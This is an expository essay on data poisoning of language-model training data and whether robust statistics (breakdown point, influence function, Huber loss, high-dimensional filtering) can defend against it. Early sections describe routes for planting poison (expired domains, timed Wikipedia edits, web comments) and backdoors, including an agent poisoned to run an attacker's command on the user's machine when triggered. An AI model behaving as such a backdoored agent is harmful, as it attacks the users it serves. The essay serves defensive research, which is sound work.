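# Breakdown point or worst-case perturbation sets: which kind of robustness protects the training of frontier AI models against data poisoning

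## How poisoned examples reach a training corpus, and what an attacker wants

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Security researchers have studied it for about twenty years. The problem has grown with large language models because developers train them on more web text than their staff could read, nearly all of it written by strangers.

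Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) are two mathematical approaches to protecting against bad data. In robust statistics, the goal is an estimate that stays near the truth even when part of the sample is corrupted. In DRO, the goal is the model whose worst expected loss is lowest over a set of distributions around the observed data. Whether either approach protects a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, depends partly on facts the theorems don't cover, namely how outsiders get text into a training set and what they hope to gain.

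### The stages of training

Developers train a frontier model in stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the usual sequence at small scale, with models of up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The paper used 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web pages, for this stage. Supervised fine-tuning follows, on example conversations that show the kind of answer the developer wants. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the model more likely to produce the better one. Reinforcement learning comes last. The model attempts tasks with checkable results, and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded.

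Outsiders can most easily poison pretraining data, since anyone can publish on the web. Hu and colleagues assume that developers privately curate the data for later training stages. That is probably true of most of it, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

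Pretraining and fine-tuning both minimise an average. Write $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the training examples, $\theta$ for the parameters, and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on example $z$. For text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, added up over the document. Training looks for

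$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

Every example carries the weight $1/n$, whoever wrote it. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, the contamination share. The quantity that training minimises then splits in two:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times(\text{average loss on clean data}) \;+\; \varepsilon\times(\text{average loss on poison}).$$

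Clean data here means the examples that the attacker has not touched. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, and some rule would cut the loss on the poison by 2 without raising the loss on the clean data, learning that rule lowers the total loss by 0.002. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the formula offsets it. Learning from a poisoned document that contradicts thousands of clean ones would raise the loss on all of them, but there is no such increase if the clean data never covers its subject.

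### Routes into a web corpus

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could edit the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this.

One attack uses expired domain names. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 to control at least 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. When they replaced 1,000 of the 400 million images in a local copy of a dataset, the resulting model misclassified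 a chosen image as the attacker intended 60% of the time.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia. Dataset builders use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, so a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in the training data even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages, but they acknowledged that bans and rate limits would keep an attacker well below those figures.

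They found no sign that anyone had used the domain route. Six of the datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that change if a file changes at all, so users can discard any image that differs from the original. This fully protects against the attack, but it also discards many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their originals. Most of the mismatches arose because sites had resized or re-encoded the images. Hashes do little to protect Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many language corpora, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

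Common Crawl is where Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a third route: comment sections, which let people put text on pages they do not own. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead they swapped poisoned text into the comments of archived pages and ran the result through the text extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is the product:

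$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013, \text{ or } 0.13\%.$$

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison overstates an attacker's reach, because getting to 0.13% would require commenting on every page in the crawl that allowed it. Some sites also have bot protections that an archived page does not show, and a commercial lab's filters may be stricter. But an attacker may need far less than 0.13%. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents (discussed in a later section), and Graf and colleagues estimate that placing that many would require trying to post on between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

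Graf and colleagues found that genuine comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time and poisoned comments 5.5%, a difference they do not regard as significant. The similar pass rates are more worrying for a defender, because the filters look for bad writing and the wrong language, and they will not catch well-written poison in the right language on either ground. Advertisements did not work as a route for poison, because their text does not appear in the page that the crawler stores.

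### The campaigns of 2026

Some people now openly try to poison training data. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to plant links that feed faulty computer code to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism, relaying a report in The Register, quoted the project's aim as "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." By August the idea had grown into a protest movement, which TechRadar covered in *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) put the following of one Reddit group at 46,000. Reddit considers the group satire and has not acted against it. Members of such groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to tell users that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

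States have more patience and money than other attackers. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts over 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages from a single pro-Kremlin network. The network publishes no original writing, only bulk copies of Russian state media and Telegram posts. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked Russian plans for imitation encyclopedias meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including a German one of about 200,000 pages.

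Most of the measured effect, however, has come through search. Many assistants fetch web pages when a user asks something, so a false page can mislead them without entering a training set. The rabies story is most likely an example. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, against 4.0% for answers in Latvian, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes the same mechanism on topics that mainstream outlets barely cover, where the models search and find only sites built to influence them.

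No change to the training algorithm would fix that. Training crawlers can access the same pages too, so at least some of those 15 million articles have probably entered a corpus, but it is unclear how many did or what effect they had. The documented poisonings of deployed systems are older and cruder. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in under a day in 2016, along with attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on a malware-scanning service. All three systems kept learning from whatever users sent them.

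### Three things an attacker might want

Poison Fountain's organisers want to make models worse at everything. Security researchers call this an availability attack, and it is the oldest kind. Early attackers sent spam filters junk mail full of ordinary words, so that the filters began to block legitimate messages. NIST observes that the damage usually appears in standard performance measures, so a developer who tests the model will notice. Simple versions may also need to poison a large share of the data, which is a great deal of text for a model trained on much of the public web. Of the three aims, this one seems the least threatening to a frontier lab.

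A propagandist or advertiser has the narrower aim of changing the model's answer to one question without affecting the rest. Graf and colleagues tested this with pairs of rivals such as Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models on text that included a little praise for one side, then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring that side. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted side 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the effect, leaving the poisoned model at 54.0% and the unpoisoned model at 51.3%. This is reassuring about brand preferences at this scale, but the result may not extend to every kind of poison.

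A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, some text or feature, is in the input. According to Souly and colleagues, the attacker wants a high attack success rate, which is the fraction of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour, and ordinary behaviour on all other prompts, so that nobody looks for the backdoor. Hu and colleagues achieved both. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, used clean data for all later training, and produced an agent that would run an attacker's command on the user's machine when the trigger was present. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

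These aims call for different guarantees. The usual measure of a model's quality is its clean risk, the expected loss on the clean distribution. General degradation raises clean risk by definition, so a proof that clean risk stays low rules it out. But if poison raises the loss by 5 on a question that makes up one prompt in a million, clean risk rises by only 0.000005, which no test would pick up. A backdoor can leave clean risk unchanged, because its trigger may never occur in clean data.

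### Two measures of how far the data moved

A guarantee also has to say how much the attacker may change, and the two traditions lean on different yardsticks. Total variation distance is the share of probability that one must reassign to turn one distribution into another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a list of possible examples,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

In a dataset of the ten numbers 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, each number has probability 0.1. If an attacker replaces the 90 with 1,090, one tenth of the probability moves, so the total variation distance between the original and altered datasets is 0.1. The distance would be the same if the new number were 91 or a billion. An attacker who replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of any dataset can move it by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation.

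Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability travels. It is the least average distance over all ways of moving the mass of $P$ onto $Q$:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,[d(x,y)],$$

where $\gamma$ is a plan that matches old values $x$ to new values $y$, and $d$ is the distance between them. Changing 90 to 1,090 moves a tenth of the mass by 1,000, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 100. Now leave the 90 alone and add 1 to all ten numbers. The Wasserstein distance is only 1. The total variation distance is 1 as well, but for total variation that is the maximum, since none of the old values survives.

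The routes into a corpus look different in total variation and in Wasserstein distance. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words. In total variation, a long page with one such comment counts as a changed document, just as if the attacker had rewritten all of it. In Wasserstein distance, the page may have hardly moved if $d$ counts edited words, but the result could differ under another choice of $d$, such as one based on meaning. A newly published propaganda page is a whole new document and may be far from anything in the clean data.

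Classical robust statistics is designed to keep an estimate close to the right one when an attacker can change a limited share of the examples arbitrarily. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is designed to keep the expected loss low when every example can shift a little. Neither guarantee is stated in terms of a trigger. Judging them as defences for a frontier model requires specifying what must stay bounded and under which changes to the data.

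## The case for outlier-resistant estimators: breakdown point and influence function

Robust statisticians assume a limit on how many examples are bad and assume nothing else about them. John Tukey, Peter Huber and Frank Hampel built the field on this idea in the 1960s, decades before anyone poisoned a language model's training data.

### Bounding the harm without modelling the attack

The founders of robust statistics had ordinary mistakes in mind. In 1973, Hampel listed measurement blunders, wrong decimal points, copying errors, and cases where just "something went wrong". Nobody can write down a probability model for that last category, so they looked for procedures that would stay reliable whatever the bad values were. A bound that holds for every possible bad value also holds for values an attacker chooses carefully.

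Tukey showed that bad data can do damage without being conspicuous. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes a 1960 passage in which Tukey argues that people will notice gross departures from the assumed distribution, so the practical worry is "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", whose effects "may be large". Poisoned web data fits this description rather well, since Graf and colleagues found that text filters passed poisoned comments about as often as genuine ones.

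Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives two reasons for caution about deleting bad examples before computing an estimate. It is hard to recognise an outlier without already having a fairly robust estimate of where the good data lie, and several outliers can mask each other. Suppose the data are the numbers 1 to 8 and a single 1,000. A rule that discards anything more than two standard deviations from the mean will remove the 1,000. If the 8 also becomes 1,000, the mean rises to 225 and the standard deviation to 414. Both bad values are then only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps them. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 5 in both cases.

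This kind of guarantee is attractive to a frontier developer because a bound over all possible poison doesn't go out of date, whereas a filter trained on known attacks gets worse as attackers learn what it detects. The target is also clear. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as correcting contamination that occurred before the statistician made any decision, so the right answer is the one the clean distribution would have given.

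### Three models of contamination

A bound of this kind needs a precise statement of what the attacker can do. There are three common ones.

Huber's mixture model is the mildest. If $P$ is the clean distribution, the data come from

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon H,$$

where $H$ can be any distribution. Each example is clean with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise comes from $H$. With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ there will be about ten bad ones, though the number varies by chance. The attacker picks $H$ without seeing the sample and has no power over the clean examples, which keep arriving in their usual proportions. Someone who publishes new web pages and leaves everyone else's alone is in roughly this position.

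The second model allows any distribution $Q$ within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$. This includes every mixture, because a mixture's distance from $P$ is $\varepsilon$ times the distance from $P$ to $H$, which is at most 1. But $Q$ can also completely omit a kind of example that makes up less than $\varepsilon$ of the clean data, which no mixture can do. Editing a Wikipedia article or taking over an expired domain is closer to this model, since the new content replaces the old.

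In the third model, an adaptive adversary inspects the whole sample of $n$ examples, chooses any $\varepsilon n$ of them, and replaces them with anything. This is again a total variation neighbourhood, but around the sample instead of the distribution behind it. Real attackers on the web rarely know this much, because developers don't publish their corpora before training on them. The model is still useful because a guarantee against the adaptive adversary also covers the weaker attackers, apart from chance variation in how many bad examples they insert.

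An attacker who can remove clean data as well as add bad data can shift the median further than one who can only add. The numbers 1 to 9 have a median of 5. Adding two very low numbers lowers it to 4, while replacing the 8 and the 9 with two very low numbers lowers it to 3.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest contamination share that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Hampel introduced it in a 1968 thesis for whole distributions: it is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which distributions within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one can carry the estimate beyond any limit. David Donoho and Huber gave the version for actual samples in 1983. As Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, write it, the breakdown point of an estimator $T$ at a sample $X$ of $n$ points is

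$$\varepsilon^*(T, X) = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X'} \lVert T(X') - T(X) \rVert = \infty \right\},$$

where $X'$ runs over all samples that differ from $X$ in at most $m$ points. The supremum, or least upper bound, covers every possible replacement, including the ones that an attacker would pick after studying the data. This is the adaptive adversary again.

The mean of the numbers 1 to 9 is 5. Replacing the 9 with 9,000,009 adds a million to the mean, and a larger number would add more. Changing one value can therefore move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/9, or $1/n$ for a sample of $n$ values, which goes to zero as the sample grows.

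An attacker must replace five of the numbers to move the median arbitrarily far. Replacing the 1 with something enormous moves the median to 6, and replacing the 2, 3 and 4 as well moves it to 7, 8 and 9. Four replacements cannot push it any higher, because five of the original numbers remain and the fifth value in order cannot lie above all of them. Replacing the four *largest* numbers with enormous ones would not move the median at all. With a fifth replacement, the bad values are in the majority and the attacker can set the median to any value, so the breakdown point is 5/9. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the general formula for the median as $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$.

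Authors differ by one in how many bad points they count towards the breakdown point. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, uses the largest number of bad points an estimator can tolerate, which gives 0 for the mean and 4/9 for the median. In large samples the difference disappears, and the breakdown points are 0 and 1/2.

### The influence function

Four bad values in nine leave the median short of breakdown, but it may still have moved from 5 to 9, which is hardly a success. The breakdown point gives no information about harm below the threshold. Hampel's influence function does this for very small amounts of contamination. Take a distribution $F$, put a tiny weight $t$ on one point $x$, and scale everything else down to make room. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes:

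$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}.$$

Here $\delta_x$ is the distribution with all its probability at $x$. The formula is an ordinary derivative, taken in the direction of one data point.

The mean of the numbers 1 to 9 is 5. If a small fraction $t$ of the weight moves to 1,000, the mean becomes $(1-t)\times 5 + t \times 1000 = 5 + 995t$, so the influence of the new point is 995. The influence of a point at $x$ is $x - 5$, which has no upper limit.

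The median is more awkward. With weight $t$ on 1,000, the median of our nine numbers stays at exactly 5 until $t$ passes 0.1, and then it jumps to 6. The derivative at zero is therefore 0, which is correct but not very informative. The formula works better for a smooth distribution. Suppose the median is $m$ and the density there is $f(m)$, meaning that a short interval of length $h$ around $m$ holds about $h f(m)$ of the probability. Putting weight $t$ far above the median means the median has to move up until it has passed another $t/2$ of the original probability, so it moves by $t/(2f(m))$. A point below pulls it down by the same amount. This gives the result that Loh derives:

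$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x - m)}{2 f(m)}.$$

For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, that is about 1.25 upwards or downwards, however far away $x$ is.

In the 2002 article, Huber describes Tukey's sensitivity curve, a version of the influence function for actual samples. It is the change in the estimate when one value $x$ is added to the data, multiplied by the new sample size. For the numbers 1 to 9, the curve for the mean is $x - 5$. For the median it is 5 for any $x$ of 6 or more, even a billion, because the median rises from 5 to 5.5.

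Researchers have also computed influence functions for neural networks, where the derivative is much harder to get right.

### Huber's loss

The median achieves this protection by ignoring most of the information in the data, since it uses only the order of the values. In 1964 Huber proposed a compromise. The mean is the value $\theta$ that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Huber's loss for a distance $r = x - \theta$ is squared near zero and absolute further out:

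$$\rho_k(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le k, \\ k|r| - \tfrac12 k^2 & \text{if } |r| > k. \end{cases}$$

The statistician chooses the threshold $k$. Estimators that minimise a sum of losses like this are called M-estimators, and ordinary language model training also minimises a sum of losses.

This works because of the derivative of the loss, which can be thought of as the pull each data point exerts on the estimate. The estimate settles where the pulls cancel. With squared loss the pull is $r$, so a point a million away pulls a million times harder than a point at distance 1. With Huber's loss the pull is $r$ up to the threshold and stays at $k$ beyond it. Suppose an attacker replaces the 1 in our nine numbers with 1,000. The mean goes from 5 to 116. With $k = 2$, Huber's estimate goes from 5 to 6, and it would also be 6 if the attacker had used a billion instead of 1,000.

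The influence function of an M-estimator is this pull divided by a constant. For Huber's loss, the constant is the share of the data within $k$ of the estimate, so the influence never exceeds $k$ divided by that share. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proved that an M-estimator of location has a breakdown point of 1/2 if its loss is symmetric and the derivative of the loss is bounded and never decreases. Huber's loss meets these conditions, so its breakdown point is 1/2.

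The table compares the three estimators for large samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The last column is each estimator's variance on clean data, relative to that of the mean.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Largest influence | Variance on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | unlimited | 1.00 |
| Huber, $k = 1$ | 1/2 | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| Median | 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.57 |

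A statistician using the median needs 57% more clean data to match the precision of the mean. Huber's loss reduces that to 11% and protects nearly as well. That seems like a small amount of extra data for the protection, at least when estimating a single number.

Huber also showed that, among M-estimators, this loss has the lowest worst-case variance under the mixture model. The best $k$ depends on $\varepsilon$, with $k = 1$ suiting contamination of about 14% and $k = 2$ about 0.8%. But the proof assumes that the contamination is symmetric around the true value. That assumption is reasonable for careless measurement but poor for an attacker, who will usually want to push the estimate in one direction.

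The median minimises the worst-case bias that such an attacker can cause. Loh's argument supposes that the clean data are normal with centre 0. Let $b$ be the median's worst shift under the mixture model. Some contaminated distribution is symmetric around $+b$, and the same distribution shifted to centre on $-b$ is also a permissible mixture of the same clean data. Any estimator that shifts with the data must give answers exactly $2b$ apart on the two, so it is wrong by at least $b$ on one of them.

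All of this applies to estimating a single number. Marusic and colleagues note that in many dimensions a bounded derivative is generally not enough for a breakdown point of 1/2.

### A local measure and a global one

The influence function measures the effect of infinitesimal contamination, while the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong, so an estimator can do well on one and badly on the other. A trimmed mean that drops the smallest and largest of our nine numbers and averages the other seven has bounded influence, because it discards a single wild value. But if two wild values fall on the same side, it discards only one and averages in the other, so its breakdown point is 2/9, well below the median's 5/9.

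Huber compared the influence function to the effect of a tiny load on a bridge, and the breakdown point to the load at which the bridge collapses.

For small $\varepsilon$, the worst shift in the estimate is approximately $\varepsilon$ times the largest influence, as Loh shows in the 2023 lectures. For the median of normal data under the mixture model, the exact worst shift is the $b$ that solves $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b) = \tfrac12$, where $\Phi(b)$ is the probability of a value below $b$. At 1% contamination, the approximate and exact shifts are both 0.013 standard deviations. At 25%, the approximation gives 0.31 and the true figure is 0.43. At 49%, the approximation gives 0.61 and the true figure is 2.06, and at 50% the true figure is infinite. Hampel's textbook, on a page that Loh reproduces, gives the rule of thumb that the approximation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown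 point and still usable up to half of it.

Attacks on web corpora poison a far smaller fraction of the data than that. At the 0.13% of documents that Graf and colleagues estimated for comment sections, poison can shift a median by at most 0.0016 standard deviations, but it can shift a mean without limit. So for anyone defending a large corpus, the size of the poison's influence on the estimate matters much more than whether the breakdown point is 10% or 50%. Huber reached a similar view on other grounds, calling uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a procedure that breaks below 5%.

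### Why the limit is one half

The median's breakdown point of 1/2 is the highest that any translation-equivariant estimator of location can have. An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. This is a natural requirement without outside knowledge of the right answer. For example, if every thermometer reads two degrees too high, the estimated temperature should also be two degrees too high.

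The proof is short. Start with six clean values, $x_1$ to $x_6$, and let an attacker add a huge number $\lambda$ to the last three:

$$A = (x_1,\; x_2,\; x_3,\; x_4 + \lambda,\; x_5 + \lambda,\; x_6 + \lambda).$$

Now subtract $\lambda$ from everything in $A$:

$$B = (x_1 - \lambda,\; x_2 - \lambda,\; x_3 - \lambda,\; x_4,\; x_5,\; x_6).$$

$B$ also differs from the clean sample in just three values. By equivariance, the estimates for $A$ and $B$ are $\lambda$ apart, so at least one is $\lambda/2$ or more from the estimate for the clean sample. Since the attacker can make $\lambda$ arbitrarily large, three bad values out of six are enough to break any equivariant estimator. Intuitively, once half the data have moved together, the sample contains no information about which half is genuine.

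The limit depends heavily on the equivariance condition. Davies and Gather (2005) observe in *Breakdown and Groups* that a breakdown point of 1 is easy to reach without it. A statistician who knows in advance that the answer lies between −1,000 and 1,000 can compute the mean and cut it off at those bounds, so the result stays finite even if every data point is bad. They think the connection is fragile even among equivariant estimators. A small set of genuine points lying almost exactly on a straight line may be recoverable even when 99% of the data are noise.

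### Which failures count

The mean with cut-offs has a perfect breakdown point, yet one planted value can move it from 5 to 1,000. This is not a failure under the definition, because 1,000 is finite. A high breakdown point therefore does not rule out large finite errors.

Davies and Gather's 2007 paper gives an example in which the definition errs in the other direction. It uses the median absolute deviation, a robust measure of spread defined as the median distance of the data from their median. They apply it to eleven values, five of which equal the median, 1.3, and get a spread of 0.2. Changing a single value from 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the eleven distances zero, so the measured spread drops to zero. By convention, a collapse to zero counts as breakdown for a measure of spread, so the breakdown point is 1/11. If only an infinite spread counted, an attacker would have to replace six values,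 and the breakdown point would be 6/11. The collapse matters in practice because a filter that rejects points lying too many spreads from the median would then reject every honest value other than 1.3.

The example also shows that the breakdown point depends on the data. In a sample of eleven distinct values, the same measure has a breakdown point of 5/11 when collapse counts as breakdown. The breakdown point can also depend on how contamination is measured. For a smooth distribution, Davies and Gather report values of 1/4 and 1/2 for the median absolute deviation under two standard measures of the distance between distributions.

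For a language model, it is harder to avoid choosing what counts as failure, because the outputs are probabilities, which cannot go to infinity. A backdoor that raises the probability of a malicious command from 0 to 1 changes it by only 1, so it would never count as breakdown if breakdown means infinite error. One could instead define breakdown as the probability passing some threshold, such as 0.01. But Davies and Gather warn in the 2005 paper that replacing infinity with a finite number loses the simplicity that made the concept useful, and the proof of the 1/2 limit no longer applies because it needs $\lambda$ to grow without bound.

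## Outlier-resistant estimation in many dimensions and in gradient descent

The median resists outliers well when estimating a single number, but a language model has billions of parameters. The coordinatewise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, still has a high breakdown point, as Blanchet and colleagues note, but its error grows with the number of dimensions.

### Small errors add up

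Suppose the clean data are normal with standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ coordinates, and an attacker controls 1% of the points. In one dimension, the attacker can shift the median by about 0.013. Bad points that lie far out on the positive side of every coordinate shift all $d$ medians by that amount at once, so the vector of medians is $0.013\sqrt{d}$ from the truth. This error is 1.3 in 10,000 dimensions and about 800 in 4 billion dimensions, the size of the largest models that Hu and colleagues trained. Neither case counts as breakdown, because the error is still finite. The squared error grows like $d\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of points the attacker controls, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

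Other simple generalisations do no better. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that it can also have an error proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ if the attacker places all the outliers in the same direction.

Tukey found an estimator without this problem in 1975. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. With $n$ data points, its squared error is of the order of $d/n$ or $\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger, and no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 100 million points in 10,000 dimensions with 1% contamination, that is 0.0001, compared with 1 for the coordinatewise median.

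Tukey's median is NP-hard to compute. A method that found it quickly for every dataset would also quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Diakonikolas and Kane describe another estimator with the same accuracy, but the number of directions it has to check grows exponentially with $d$.

### Filtering along the direction of excess variance

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first fast algorithm whose error does not grow with dimension. The algorithm repeatedly filters the data and relies on the fact that high-dimensional outliers can do a lot of damage without any of them looking unusual.

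In 10,000 dimensions, a clean point from the normal distribution above lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the centre. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can put every bad point at distance 100 in the same direction. A rule that deletes distant points can't separate these from the clean ones, yet they move the mean by 1% of 100, which is 1. If the attacker scattered the bad points in random directions, they might be impossible to recognise, but their effects on the mean would mostly cancel. The filter therefore only has to catch outliers that shift the mean in a shared direction.

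Outliers that pull together leave a trace in the variance. Along the line that points towards the outliers, the clean data have variance 1, and the outliers raise it to about 100. More generally, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\Delta$, those points must lie about $\Delta/\varepsilon$ out on average, which adds roughly

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

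to the variance in that direction. For the same shift in the mean, rarer outliers are easier to see. Moving the mean by 0.1 adds 1 to the variance if the outliers are 1% of the data, and 10 if they are 0.1%.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the remaining points and the direction in which they vary most (the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix).
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and report the mean.
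3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, and remove every point that scores above the threshold, along with the top scorer.
4. Return to step 1.

In the example, the outliers score $99^2 = 9{,}801$ and clean points rarely score above 40. A random threshold will almost always fall between the two, so one round removes all the outliers and keeps the clean data. Real outliers overlap more with the clean points, so the filter will delete some of both. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that scores only the most extreme fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points. They prove that each round removes, on average, at least as many outliers as clean points. Since there are only $\varepsilon n$ outliers, the loss of clean data is likely to stay small.

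Making this practical took some work. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases because several steps were too conservative. An improved version scaled to hundreds of dimensions. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) gives an example with more than one cluster of outliers, where filtering may remove many clean points.

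### The stability condition

The filter needs to know how clean data behave, and the assumption that makes it work is called stability. In words, deleting any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean points must barely change their mean or their variance in any direction. To state it exactly, scale the clean distribution to have variance 1 in every direction, and let $\mu$ be its mean. A clean sample $S$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if, for every direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) and every subset $S'$ that keeps at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ of the points,

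$$\left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x \in S'} v\cdot(x-\mu)\right| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x \in S'} \big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2 - 1\right| \le \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of dimensions appears in neither bound. To see why it also drops out of the final error, suppose the filter has stopped, so the variance is at most $1+\lambda$ in every direction. Let $D$ be the distance between the average of the remaining outliers and the average of the remaining clean points. Along the line that joins those two averages, the gap between them contributes about $\varepsilon D^2$ to the variance. By stability, the clean points already account for at least about $1 - \delta^2/\varepsilon$. This leaves little room for $\varepsilon D^2$, so $D$ is at most of the order of $\delta/\varepsilon + \sqrt{\lambda/\varepsilon}$. The outliers move the mean by $\varepsilon D$,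 which gives

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}.$$

The coordinatewise median makes a separate error in each of the $d$ coordinates, and these errors add up. The filter's whole error lies in one direction, which it has already checked.

For normal data, $\delta$ is on the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, or about 0.02 at 1% contamination. If we know only that the variance is bounded, $\delta$ is on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 0.1. Both figures are the same in ten dimensions as in 4 billion.

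The amount of data needed still grows with dimension. The sample must be large enough for the clean points to be stable in every direction at once, which for normally distributed data takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ points. At 1% contamination, that is 100 million points for 10,000 dimensions and 40 trillion for 4 billion dimensions. For comparison, Hu and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens.

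Stability can also fail because of what the clean data contain. If 1% of the *clean* points lay at distance 100 in one direction, they would look exactly like the outliers in the example, and the filter would delete them.

### From means to gradients

Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, also estimates means. The gradient of the loss on one example is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Each training step averages the gradients over a batch of $n$ examples and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

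$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(\theta_t; z_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is an ordinary average, so a single example with a large enough gradient can send the parameters anywhere. The natural remedy is to treat each example's gradient as a data point and estimate the mean gradient robustly.

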